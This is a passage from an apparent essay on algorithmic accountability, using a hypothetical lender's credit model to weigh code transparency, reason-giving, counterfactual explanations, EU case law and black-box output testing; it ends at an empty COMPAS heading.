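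Suppose the lender's network has 5 million weights and uses each of them once per application. To check a refusal by hand, the applicant would have to do about 5 million multiplications, which would take 58 days without sleep at one a second. A computer removes that difficulty, but she still doesn't know what the intermediate numbers stand for. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* reports the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. Faster machines help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

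Humphreys's stronger definition, essential opacity, depends on the nature of the person trying to know. Greif reads this to mean that opacity is essential only so far as that person has no realistic way around their limitations. A different knower, perhaps another computer, might be able to know what that person cannot. Humphreys also allows that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate. His definition therefore describes a real limit on what people can follow in practice, but new tools or mathematics could move it.

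The claim that no method could reveal a system's reasons, even in principle, is much stronger, and the fact that today's engineers are baffled by a system cannot settle it. A digital computer carries out definite steps, and somebody could record every one, so the claim would have to mean that no description of those steps is both faithful and simple enough for a person to grasp. Greif gives one reason for pessimism. Computers build models of everything from the same few basic operations, so a single operation represents nothing by itself, whereas a single brushstroke in a painting may already represent something. People have to supply the meaning by interpreting what many operations do together, but that doesn't show that such interpretation is impossible. The formal results that bear on the question are better discussed alongside attempts to interpret real networks.

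### Heartbleed and the News Feed

In Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, danah boyd argues that algorithmic transparency creates false hope, is "technically untenable" and obscures the real politics. The text comes from remarks that boyd, who founded the research institute, prepared for a roundtable at the European Parliament in November 2016.

The main example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on for encryption. Because of a programmer's mistake, an outsider could ask a server to repeat a short message, overstate the message's length, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. The mistake entered the code in 2011 and nobody identified it until 2014, even though the code was public, everyone agreed on what it should do, many businesses had an interest in it being correct, and thousands of able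 computer scientists worked with it regularly.

Heartbleed counts against the Spanish Supreme Court's hope that outside readers will find flaws a program's makers have missed, because they may take a long time to find them. Programmers can use a library without reading it, so probably far fewer people had examined the code than boyd suggests. But Heartbleed is poor evidence that complex systems cannot be made transparent. People had written OpenSSL line by line, and once someone found the mistake, programmers could explain it in a sentence and fix it. Readers of public code can overlook the reason for a program's behavior even when the code contains it, which is a different problem from a neural network whose code does not contain the reason.

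A second example, Facebook's News Feed, is closer to the lender's network. The feed personalises what each user sees by comparing that user's data with everyone else's. According to boyd, outsiders would learn nothing from the algorithm without the data, and handing over the data would violate users' privacy. This conflict between transparency and privacy is open to compromise, because De Laat's oversight bodies could have both the algorithm and the data. Whether they would then understand the feed is a separate question from privacy.

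The remark about politics seems to be boyd's best point, and it partly undermines the second premise. Some retailers use scheduling software that spreads labour as efficiently as possible, and their workers get erratic hours and double shifts without sleep. Nobody has to study the program to see why, because the retailer told the programmers what to maximise. The most important part of the explanation in such a case is an instruction that a person gave, and a forum can ask that person to defend it. Efforts to open the code might even distract from doing so. Data & Society concludes that society first has to define what it means by fairness, since programmers cannot build to an undefined standard.

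### Seeing without understanding

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limitations of transparency, and many of them have little to do with complexity. For instance, exposure may fail to shame an organisation that is too powerful to care, or an organisation may bury the one important page among thousands. Either problem could arise with a formula as simple as the lender's two-line one.

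More fundamentally, they argue that seeing a system differs from understanding it. They point to education, where reformers have long found that children learn how a complex system works by handling it. Seymour Papert's programming language Logo, for example, let children build small models and watch what happened when they changed something. On this view, a person who only looks at a system's parts, even all of them, lacks the kind of contact that produces understanding. This is persuasive, but it supports giving examiners a running copy of the system to experiment with, as well as its files, and doesn't show that examiners with both would fail to understand it.

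Ananny and Crawford also argue that even the makers of some systems cannot fully understand them. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. The usual explanation was that the training data contained too few Black faces, but the app had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs, and skilled engineers with total access could not say precisely where the fault arose. Locating a fault precisely is a demanding standard, however. People could still ask Google why it had released the app without catching such an offensive error, and Google could answer without locating the fault in the network.

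Change over time is a separate difficulty. The source code, training data and test data together would give only a snapshot, Ananny and Crawford write, if a system goes on learning or if its settings and users keep shifting. Imagine that the lender retrains its network every night. The applicant is refused on Monday, and the watchdog receives Thursday's weights. If the lender has kept Monday's version, the watchdog can run that instead, so the obstacle may be poor record-keeping rather than impossibility. Some facts are harder to preserve. A program might, for an instant, compute a number that corresponds to an applicant's race and never store it, and a freedom-of-information request could not obtain a record that no longer exists. An agency could be told to log such numbers in future, but somebody would first have to know which ones mattered. (How well disclosure works for real systems that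 keep changing is an empirical question for later.)

### How much somebody has to see

Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its relevant elements, so a system can be opaque, even essentially opaque, to somebody who knows nearly everything about it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, therefore treats opacity as a matter of degree. The objection usually shows only that nobody can *fully* see why a decision came out as it did, but its conclusion requires that nobody can see *enough* to hold someone accountable.

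How much of the network someone needs to understand depends on the complaint. If the applicant's file overstates her arrears, the lender can correct the entry and run the network again. If the network now approves her, the error caused the refusal, and the lender can establish this without understanding any of the weights. If the complaint is that the network turns away seasonal workers who would have repaid, the regulator may need to know whether the network is responding to something relevant about their finances or merely penalising them for a gap in their employment. Partial knowledge of the network may not be enough to settle that. The objection is therefore stronger against some demands for accountability than others, and nobody can infer from a model's size alone which demands will fail.

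The lender also has to account for its decision to use this network, because accountability in Bovens's sense covers an actor's conduct. It can be asked why it relies on a model whose refusals it cannot explain. Ananny and Crawford similarly suggest that if people with total access to a system cannot describe its failures, accountability may mean asking whether anyone should deploy or build it. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll goes further and calls inscrutability a fallacy, because people can always examine the choices behind a system. This does not tell the applicant why she was refused, but it stops the lender from using its model's complexity as an excuse.

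### Contesting a decision that nobody can explain

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, accepts much of the objection but argues that some useful transparency is still possible. He separates "outward" transparency, about a system's purposes, its abilities and whether a customer is dealing with a machine, from "functional" transparency about its inner workings. Outward transparency mostly requires honesty. Functional transparency can concern a particular decision or the system in general. A prisoner whom the risk-scoring program COMPAS rates at 80% may want to know why he got that score, or how the program weighs its 137 questions in general. Knowing the general weighting and his answers would explain the score. But if he scored very high on a few key measures, he might get a useful explanation of his score even if nobody could describe the whole system.

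Walmsley thinks functional transparency is difficult or impossible for many learned systems. Sometimes it would also defeat the purpose of using machine learning, since an organisation that already knew which considerations mattered would not need a model to find them. He tentatively proposes that people should be able to contest decisions in these cases instead. A person can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how it was made. A human reviewer could consider the challenge, users could judge the system's fairness while developers are still building it, or the model could treat successful challenges as errors to learn from, much as a music service learns from songs that its users reject.

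This works well when the person knows independently what the right answer was. The widowed pensioner whom BOSCO rejected could compare her red flag with the law. The lender's applicant can't make a similar check, because the network predicts whether she would repay, and no fact available when the lender decides shows that she would. If the lender refuses her, she never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Walmsley suggests feeding back the cases in which borrowers repaid after the model predicted they wouldn't, but the lender will see those cases only if it sometimes lends despite such a prediction. He also notes that discrimination is easier to detect in statistics about a whole group than to confirm in a single case, where the organisation can often find a plausible defence. Both problems make it hard for a refused applicant to contest the decision.

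Walmsley would make the human reviewer responsible for the final decision, which gives a forum someone to question. But he also reports experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. If reviewers behave the same way, they will tend to confirm the refusal, with no more insight into it than the applicant has. Contestability therefore seems valuable alongside whatever explanation is available, but a weak substitute when there is none.

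### The comparison with human decision-makers

If accountability required seeing what really produced a decision, hardly any human decision would be accountable. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) collects evidence that people are often mistaken about why they decide as they do. One researcher quoted in the paper says that loan officers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed person does better than a dishevelled one. Prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, even though judges try to ignore it. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for support. Appeal courts are also reluctant to disturb a trial judge's discretion or impression of a witness.

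People nevertheless accept the reasons that officials give, and Zerilli and colleagues think they are right to. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says we can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by treating the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, that explains her decision, and an account of her neurons would only get in the way. Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should be explained at a similar level, for example by how much each factor counted, and that asking for their inner workings applies a double standard. Their main example is a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee conceded that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, but still wanted regulators to be able to insist on more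 transparent ones in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if that made them less accurate.

The comparison undermines the first premise of the impossibility objection. Courts and parliaments hold officials to account without seeing into their heads, so accountability cannot require access to a decision-maker's inner workings. But the comparison gives advocates of disclosure little support, because those who make it accept that the inner workings may be inaccessible and deny that this matters.

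The argument also depends on humans and algorithms being alike in the relevant respects. Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that one algorithm can decide for millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country, and that high stakes justify a strict standard whoever decides. That is fair, but a supreme court publishes its reasons, whereas BOSCO returned only a red flag. They also consider the objection that an algorithm cannot be punished, and answer that only humans need the threat of punishment, since only humans have motives that lead them astray. This overlooks the motives of the organisation behind the algorithm, such as a lender that may prefer a profitable model to a fair one.

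Two philosophers who defend a double standard for algorithms and people argue that an explanation in terms of beliefs can leave out what matters most. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 Max and the control system pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the design relied so heavily on a single sensor, and an explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high would have left that out. Engineers are responsible for a control system and can redesign it, whereas nobody can redesign a brain, so these philosophers would ask for more transparency from algorithms than from people wherever it is feasible. The example cannot show that such transparency is feasible for a learned network, because engineers designed the aircraft's system.

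The same two philosophers doubt that there is always anything like a reason behind a network's output that could be reported. To decide whether a picture contains a dog, an image classifier might rely on the quantity x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody could turn that quantity into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A loan applicant can at least dispute the reason a loan officer gives, even if that reason is false.

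In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI may be no less transparent than people but denies that this is good enough. Hill judges opacity by what the hidden processes are likely to do. Human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe, whereas models learn from very different data, for different goals, and change quickly. An official's unconscious hunches will not lead to a decision to turn the universe into paper clips, the outcome that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined if a powerful AI pursued a badly chosen goal. Hill's more ordinary worry is discrimination, because humans are racist in predictable ways, while a model might develop new forms of racism hidden behind plausible reasons.

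Hill overstates the contrast for any single system, since a network that nobody retrains will treat the same application identically every time, while two loan officers may not. The contrast holds better for AI systems as a class, because lenders and regulators have long experience of how loan officers go wrong and much less of what a network might make of the hour at which somebody applied. But Hill explains only why people should want more transparency from AI than from humans, not how they could get it. If he and the impossibility objection are both right, that supports keeping opaque systems away from important decisions. Hill says we should not entrust decisions to people either if their hidden processes were as varied and as indifferent to our concerns as an AI's might be. Without the network, the lender would have to go back to its formula, or to another model that people can follow,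 even if it predicted repayment less well.

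## The case for giving reasons and purposes instead of code

A lender that cannot trace its neural network's calculations may still be able to explain what the network is for, why it uses the inputs it does, how often it is wrong, and what would have led the lender to approve a particular applicant it refused. Defenders of reason-giving think accountability consists mostly of answers like these. They consider reasons no less valuable than code, because someone with the code would still need to ask for them.

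### The choices behind a system

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) makes the boldest version of this argument. It calls the idea of an inscrutable computer system a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing is being described. Responsibility belongs to the people who built the mechanism for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use, even if critics cannot follow how it works. In the lender's case, people decided to predict repayment, picked the past loans to learn from, let the network see the hour of each application and accepted a certain error rate. They can defend or fail to defend each of these decisions, whatever the network's weights are.

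Kroll would therefore extend demands for transparency to the whole design process. An overseer would ask:

- who set the system's requirements, and how
- which alternatives the developers considered, and why they rejected them
- whether a harmful result comes from this design in particular or would have come from any design
- how the developers know that the working system meets its requirements

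Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices already answer such questions. They begin with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must always move the right part of the wing, so the designers may fit several motors in case one fails. The engineers then write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. The lender could adopt the invariant that an extra month of arrears must never improve anyone's chance of a loan. Developers can build some kinds of model to guarantee this. An applicant could understand the guarantee, and an expert could check it, even if neither could say what any single weight does.

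Design review can also catch bad reasons. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and repay more often. Kroll thinks reviewers should reject such a model because dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy. Reviewers need to know that the model uses clothing, but not how clothing interacts with everything else in the network.

Sometimes developers run a learning program on whatever data they have without doing this thinking. Kroll accepts that the resulting model may be very hard to understand, but he blames the people who chose to build it that way, perhaps out of laziness, and would call their conduct malpractice. He also objects to treating a system's harms as unforeseeable, like an unlucky form of pollution, because this excuses the failures in advance.

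The argument is more useful to an overseer than to the refused applicant. Design documents record what people intended, but a learned model may have found another way to predict repayment. Kroll would therefore require careful validation, which relies partly on tests instead of reasons. He also concedes that the people who need design records usually cannot get them and that many developers keep poor ones. A charge of malpractice also needs a standard of care, but when he wrote, the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour in building software was "almost entirely unexplored".

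General-purpose models raise another problem for the argument. A lender might now use a large language model to assess applications, although the company that trained the model never decided that it was fit for lending. On Kroll's reasoning, the lender made that decision and must produce the evidence for it. That seems right, but the lender may know very little about how the company built the model, so it couldn't explain the design in much detail.

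Kroll wants explanations to cover the decisions that designers made, since somebody can always explain those. He does not want the law to give each applicant a right to an explanation. An explanation of one refusal cannot show how the lender treats seasonal workers as a group. It can also be a plausible but wrong "just-so" story, and people tend to believe a machine's answers too readily. European law takes the opposite approach to individual rights, while American administrative law is closer to his view.

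### What an American agency has to explain

Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can satisfy American legal demands for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. An agency can still do this when it uses a learned model, because neither fishbowl nor reasoned transparency, as the law stands, requires anything close to total openness.

The legal tests for agency decisions make it plausible that reasons and purposes could be enough without code. A court can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or cannot connect the facts it found with its choice. In due process cases, courts usually weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how much further safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Judges developed these tests for human officials and have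 never required an agency to reproduce every step in an official's thinking.

Suppose a city uses a neural network to decide which restaurants to inspect first, so that a limited number of inspectors can find more violations of food safety rules. To explain the network's design, the city would list the inputs, say what the network learned to predict and justify its trade-off between missed violations and wasted visits. To explain the network's functioning, the city would report how well it did on inspections outside the training data and show that the program ran as intended. A judge could decide from these explanations, without seeing the network's weights, whether using it was reasonable.

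Chicago has used machine learning to direct its restaurant inspectors, and Coglianese and Lehr cite similar uses in choosing tax returns to audit and fishing boats to check. A human official still makes the final decision in these cases. If an inspector finds rats in the kitchen, the rats are an ordinary reason for a penalty, and it hardly matters why the algorithm selected that restaurant. Coglianese and Lehr expect agencies to eventually let algorithms decide cases by themselves. The algorithm's prediction would then have to serve as the reason for the penalty.

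A statistical prediction might be a poor reason for a decision about a person. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that learning algorithms predict without directly supporting conclusions about causes. An agency that stopped a woman's benefit because a network predicted fraud could show that such predictions are usually right, but it might not be able to point to anything she had done. Coglianese and Lehr's claim is about what the law requires, so it would still hold if courts accepted statistical reliability as a reason. A critic could reply that the law would then require too little. The Houston teachers' case suggests that some judges would want more when a person's job is at stake.

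The argument also covers only government agencies. Since the 1970s, private lenders in the United States have had a separate duty to give applicants they refuse the specific reasons.

### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual explanation is the most direct way to give one person a reason without giving her the system. With an income of €28,000 and 4 months of arrears, the lender's applicant scored 44, 6 points short of the cut-off. The lender can look for changes that would have closed the gap:

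1. With her arrears unchanged, each extra thousand of income adds 2 points, so she needed 3 more. An income of 31 gives 62 − 12 = 50.
2. With her income unchanged, each month less of arrears adds 3 points, so she needed 2 fewer. Two months of arrears gives 56 − 6 = 50.
3. A mixture also works. An income of 29.5 and 3 months of arrears gives 59 − 9 = 50.

The letter can then tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of €31,000, or with 2 months of arrears.

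With the network, the lender has no formula to solve, but it can search for a change that would get her approved. A program starts from her real application, changes one or more details, runs the network on the new version and checks whether the refusal becomes an approval. After many attempts, it reports the smallest change that worked. The program never has to interpret a weight, so the method avoids much of the impossibility objection. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 partly for this reason.

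Which change is smallest, however, depends on the scale used to compare income with arrears. If the program treats €1,000 of income and one month of arrears as equal steps, the change in arrears is smaller, at 2 steps against 3. But suppose that applicants' incomes typically differ by €10,000 and their arrears by 2 months. Measured against those differences, the change in income is smaller, because €3,000 is less than a third of the typical difference in income, while 2 months equals the typical difference in arrears. The program would then report income instead. Both answers are true, so whoever sets the scale decides which one the applicant sees.

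If she was never more than 2 months behind, she can tell from the letter that an error in her file led the lender to refuse her the loan. If she assumes the rule is a simple sum, she can also work out that the lender treats a month of arrears as equivalent to €1,500 of yearly income, and she may want to dispute that.

The letter is less reliable as advice. She cannot undo past arrears. She might raise her income to 31 over the next year, but if she fell behind for another 2 months in the meantime, she would score 62 − 18 = 44 again. The lender might also have changed its rule by then. With the network, a better-paid job would also change other entries, such as how long she had been with her employer, and those changes might count against her.

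The letter also doesn't justify deducting 3 points for each month, setting the cut-off at 50 or counting arrears at all. The commentary *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado* raises this problem with data such as place of residence, which may correlate with default without reflecting whether the person can pay. It argues that lenders should use only data that directly reflect an applicant's financial capacity. A letter could accurately state that a different address would have secured the loan, and the applicant would still have good grounds for thinking that a bad reason to refuse it.

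### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and a well-known 2017 article denied in its title that the right existed. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR does give people this right.

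The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her by computer and found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, but lost in October 2019. The court found that it had not told CK enough to understand her score. The agency had said little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It added nothing after the ruling, but the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that CK had received enough information, so she went to court herself.

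The Vienna court that heard this second case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list came close to literal transparency. It included the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

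The information the agency had sent CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the operator had turned her away for poor credit standing, so the Vienna court wanted a way to check the explanation. The judges observed that if she had no right to verify an explanation, any company could supply a false one. They asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the GDPR requires.

The Court of Justice reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. CK could therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the agency used.

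A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula "such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The duty applies even when the operations are complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in the data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation), but left that for the Vienna court to decide.

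In CK's case, the word "actually" means that the agency has to account for the score the operator acted on. If the agency reported a different score to CK, it also has to explain the difference.

Under this test, the lender could probably satisfy the law by sending its two-line formula with a sentence of explanation, since the formula isn't complex. Sending the network's weights would not be enough. Later the same year, Spain's Supreme Court held that an explanation of BOSCO was no substitute for its code. Despite their apparent conflict, the two rulings serve different needs, since CK wanted to contest one decision about herself, while Civio wanted to check a public program on everybody's behalf.

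On trade secrets, the judgment supports the narrower of commentators' two readings. If a company claims that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the Court of Justice ruled that member states cannot fix the outcome in advance. The Court did not guarantee CK the formula or adopt the expert's list.

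### Newer European rights

The right that CK used covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". In an earlier case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain just because its client made the final choice. But a lender might owe no such explanation if its staff genuinely considered each application and treated the score as one factor among several. Two newer laws partly fill this gap.

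| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Made on the basis of output from a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects that she considers harmful | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, though perhaps without effect until 2 December 2027 |
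| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a human review | 20 November 2026 |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 86 would cover the lender's network, even if an employee signed every refusal. It would probably not cover the written formula, because the Act is not meant for programs that only carry out rules people have written. Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law provides the same right.

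The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. But an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The postponed part is chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

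Article 86 is in chapter IX, so its start date seems not to have moved. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, and a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that provision applies. The duty on developers to make high-risk systems clear enough for their customers to interpret has also been postponed. A lender that bought its network might have to give an explanation before its supplier has to provide the means of giving one.

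The consumer credit rules are likely to be the most useful to the refused applicant. They apply to both the formula and the network, whether or not a human took part, and they provide for a new review of the application as well as an explanation. However, they come from a directive, which each country has to write into its own law, and at the start of December 2026 they had been in force for barely two weeks.

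### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. More than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, and the Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

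The summary published by the European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives two legal grounds for the fine. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences, and Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The grounds do not include Article 15, the right CK used, under which an individual can ask for an explanation. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, CNIL, stresses "the complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions.

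The Uber case is similar to CK's because Article 13, like Article 15, requires meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and the Court of Justice treats the two articles as parts of a whole. But Article 13 concerns what Uber should have told all its drivers beforehand, while an explanation under Article 15 responds to one person's request. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority did not divide the fine between its two findings, so the amount imposed for poor information is unknown.

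The Uber case shows a limit of giving reasons. Even if Uber had sent every suspended driver an excellent explanation, its software would still have cut off their income without a person reviewing the suspension first. Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine, and has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

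Elsewhere, the duty to explain has been directly enforced in some cases. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered Schufa to explain how it had calculated individual scores. The Dutch authority has been drafting guidance on how specific an explanation must be. It also found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make it easier for companies to make fully automated decisions.

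### Who controls the explanation

The European lawyers' objection, that whoever writes an explanation controls the story, applies even to a lender that tells no lies. Suppose its rule also takes 10 points from everyone in a certain poor district. An applicant there with an income of 29 and no arrears scores 58 − 10 = 48, and the lender refuses her. It can truthfully tell her either that an income of 30 would have been enough or that the same application from another address would have scored 58. The lender has an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation, since she would respond to it by looking for better pay but might well take the second to a regulator.

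The Court of Justice has narrowed this choice by requiring that the applicant be able to understand which of her data the lender used, including her address. But the lender could list her address among twenty inputs and still give only the counterfactual about income.

Defenders of reason-giving can reply that people can contest a reason in a way that they cannot contest code. An instruction to subtract 3 points for each month of arrears is neither true nor false. But if the lender says it subtracts them because borrowers with arrears default more often, a regulator can ask for the figures. If the lender says an applicant's file shows 4 months of arrears, she can produce her bank statements. Giving reasons also constrains the lender's later decisions. If it tells one applicant that an income of 31 would have been enough with 4 months of arrears, then refuses another with the same income and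 arrears, it will have to say what else it counted.

This is a good reply when the lender exercises its own judgement, because the dispute is then about whether that judgement was sound. It is weaker for a program like BOSCO, because people can contest the code itself by comparing it with the law.

The reply also doesn't address false explanations. CK could tell there was a problem because the agency's favorable account of her credit contradicted the operator's refusal. If the agency had invented a plausible reason for a bad score, she would have had no sign that anything was wrong. So someone other than the applicant has to compare the explanation with the system. Even honest companies' explanations may not match their decisions, but that is a separate question.

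The Court of Justice gave supervisory authorities and courts a way to make that comparison when a company claims secrecy, much as de Laat proposes for oversight bodies. It is uncertain whether they will have the time. European regulators warned in July 2026 that they were stretched by rising numbers of complaints, due partly to AI. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK first won in court, and her case then had to go back to Vienna for a decision on what the agency must tell her.

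## The case for testing inputs and outputs

Proponents of input-output testing think accountability should start with a system's decisions. A regulator who doubts a lender's explanation can set it aside and look at whom the lender approves. A refusal affects an applicant the same way whether it came from a two-line formula or from millions of weights, and the lender is responsible for it either way. People can count and compare a network's decisions even if the impossibility objection is right that nobody can read the network itself.

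In *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, Rieke, Bogen and Robinson define black box testing as any examination of a system without access to its internal structure or code. They looked at many real attempts to scrutinise automated systems and found that much of the most successful work was not very technical. For example, the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney, without using Google's code, searched Google for a fixed list of names and noted the advertisements that appeared. Advertisements containing the word "arrest" came up more often for names that suggested a Black person than for names that suggested a white one, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

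### Auditing the lender

Suppose the regulator suspects that the lender's network treats seasonal workers badly. The regulator first needs a question it can answer from the network's outputs. It could ask whether the lender approves a smaller share of seasonal workers, but the answer could be yes simply because seasonal workers earn less. It could instead ask whether the network refuses seasonal workers whom it would approve if they had permanent jobs at the same pay, which requires a different test.

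For the second question, the regulator chooses 200 real applications from people with permanent jobs, because invented ones might combine details unrealistically and so show little about how the network treats actual customers. It then copies each application, changes only the type of employment, and runs both versions, so any difference in the result must come from that change. The Consumer Federation of America used the same method on insurers. It requested quotes with one test profile, varying only the marital status, and found that insurers quoted higher prices to single, separated, widowed and divorced customers than to married ones.

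Suppose the network gives the same answer to both versions in 170 of the 200 pairs. In 24 of the other 30 it approves only the permanent employee, and in 6 it approves only the seasonal worker. If the type of employment made no difference on balance, those 30 pairs should split roughly evenly, like 30 tosses of a coin. A split of 24 to 6 or worse, in either direction, would happen by chance only about once in 700 times. (The network itself involves no chance, because it always gives the same answer to the same application. The uncertainty arises because the regulator tested only 200 applications and another 200 might have given a different count.)

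Paired cases can also miss the effects of traits that tend to accompany the one being tested. Real seasonal workers usually have gaps in their employment, but the regulator's copies kept the unbroken records of permanent employees. If the network penalises gaps, it could pass this test and still reject most of the seasonal workers who apply. To detect this, the regulator would have to run another set of pairs in which it added a gap, and it would only think to do so if it already suspected that gaps mattered.

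### What outputs reveal about the rule

Testing can sometimes recover the rule as well as its effects. Suppose the lender still uses its written formula and keeps it secret, but tells applicants their scores. A tester who knows that the score is a weighted sum of income and arrears has to find three numbers: the points for each thousand of income, the points for each month of arrears, and any fixed number of points that everybody gets. Three well-chosen applications are enough:

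1. An income of 20 with no arrears scores 40.
2. An income of 30 with no arrears scores 60. The extra 10 thousand added 20 points, so each thousand is worth 2. That accounts for all 40 points in the first score, so there is no fixed amount.
3. An income of 30 with 4 months of arrears scores 48. The arrears cost 12 points, or 3 a month.

She now has the whole formula and needs only the cut-off, which the lender may well state in its letters.

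If the lender answers only yes or no, she has to search for the boundary between refusal and approval. For an applicant with no arrears, she tries incomes of €50,000 and €25,000, and both are approved. She then tries €12,000, €18,000, €22,000 and €24,000, and all four are refused, so the boundary is between €24,000 and €25,000. A similar search with 4 months of arrears takes another 6 applications and puts the boundary between €30,000 and €31,000. After 12 applications, she knows only that an applicant with 4 months of arrears needs €5,000 to €7,000 more income than one with none. Finding both boundaries to the nearest €100 would take about 8 more applications.

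She could not work out the numbers 2, 3 and 50 from yes-or-no answers alone, because a lender that gave 4 points for each thousand, subtracted 6 for each month and set the cut-off at 100 would approve exactly the same people.

The network is much harder because the tester does not know what form its calculation takes. Even an application with only 30 yes-or-no details could be filled in more than a billion ways. She can train her own model on the inputs and outputs she has collected, and study that model as a stand-in. Rieke and colleagues describe how the US Federal Reserve did this with 3.7 million anonymous credit records and concluded that nothing in a credit history was serving as a proxy for race. But a stand-in can closely match a system's outputs while calculating them differently.

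### Group rates and the four-fifths rule

The regulator can use the lender's ordinary records to answer its first question, what share of seasonal workers get loans. Suppose the lender approved 40 of 200 seasonal workers and 60 of 200 permanent employees. The approval rates are 20% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67.

American employment practice has a benchmark for such ratios, the four-fifths rule. A selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group may indicate disparate impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York law on hiring software, stresses that this is a rule of thumb and that a low ratio is a reason to investigate further. The rule does not apply to European loans, but a ratio of 0.67 would fall below its 80% threshold.

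With these numbers, the difference in approval rates is probably not due to chance. If the true rates were equal, samples of this size would show a gap of 10 percentage points or more only about 2% of the time. But the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.94, so the regulator has good evidence that the rates differ and much weaker evidence that the ratio is below 0.8. If the lender had approved 4 of 20 applicants from one group and 6 of 20 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but samples that small would give almost no evidence that the true rates differ.

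### COMPAS in Broward County

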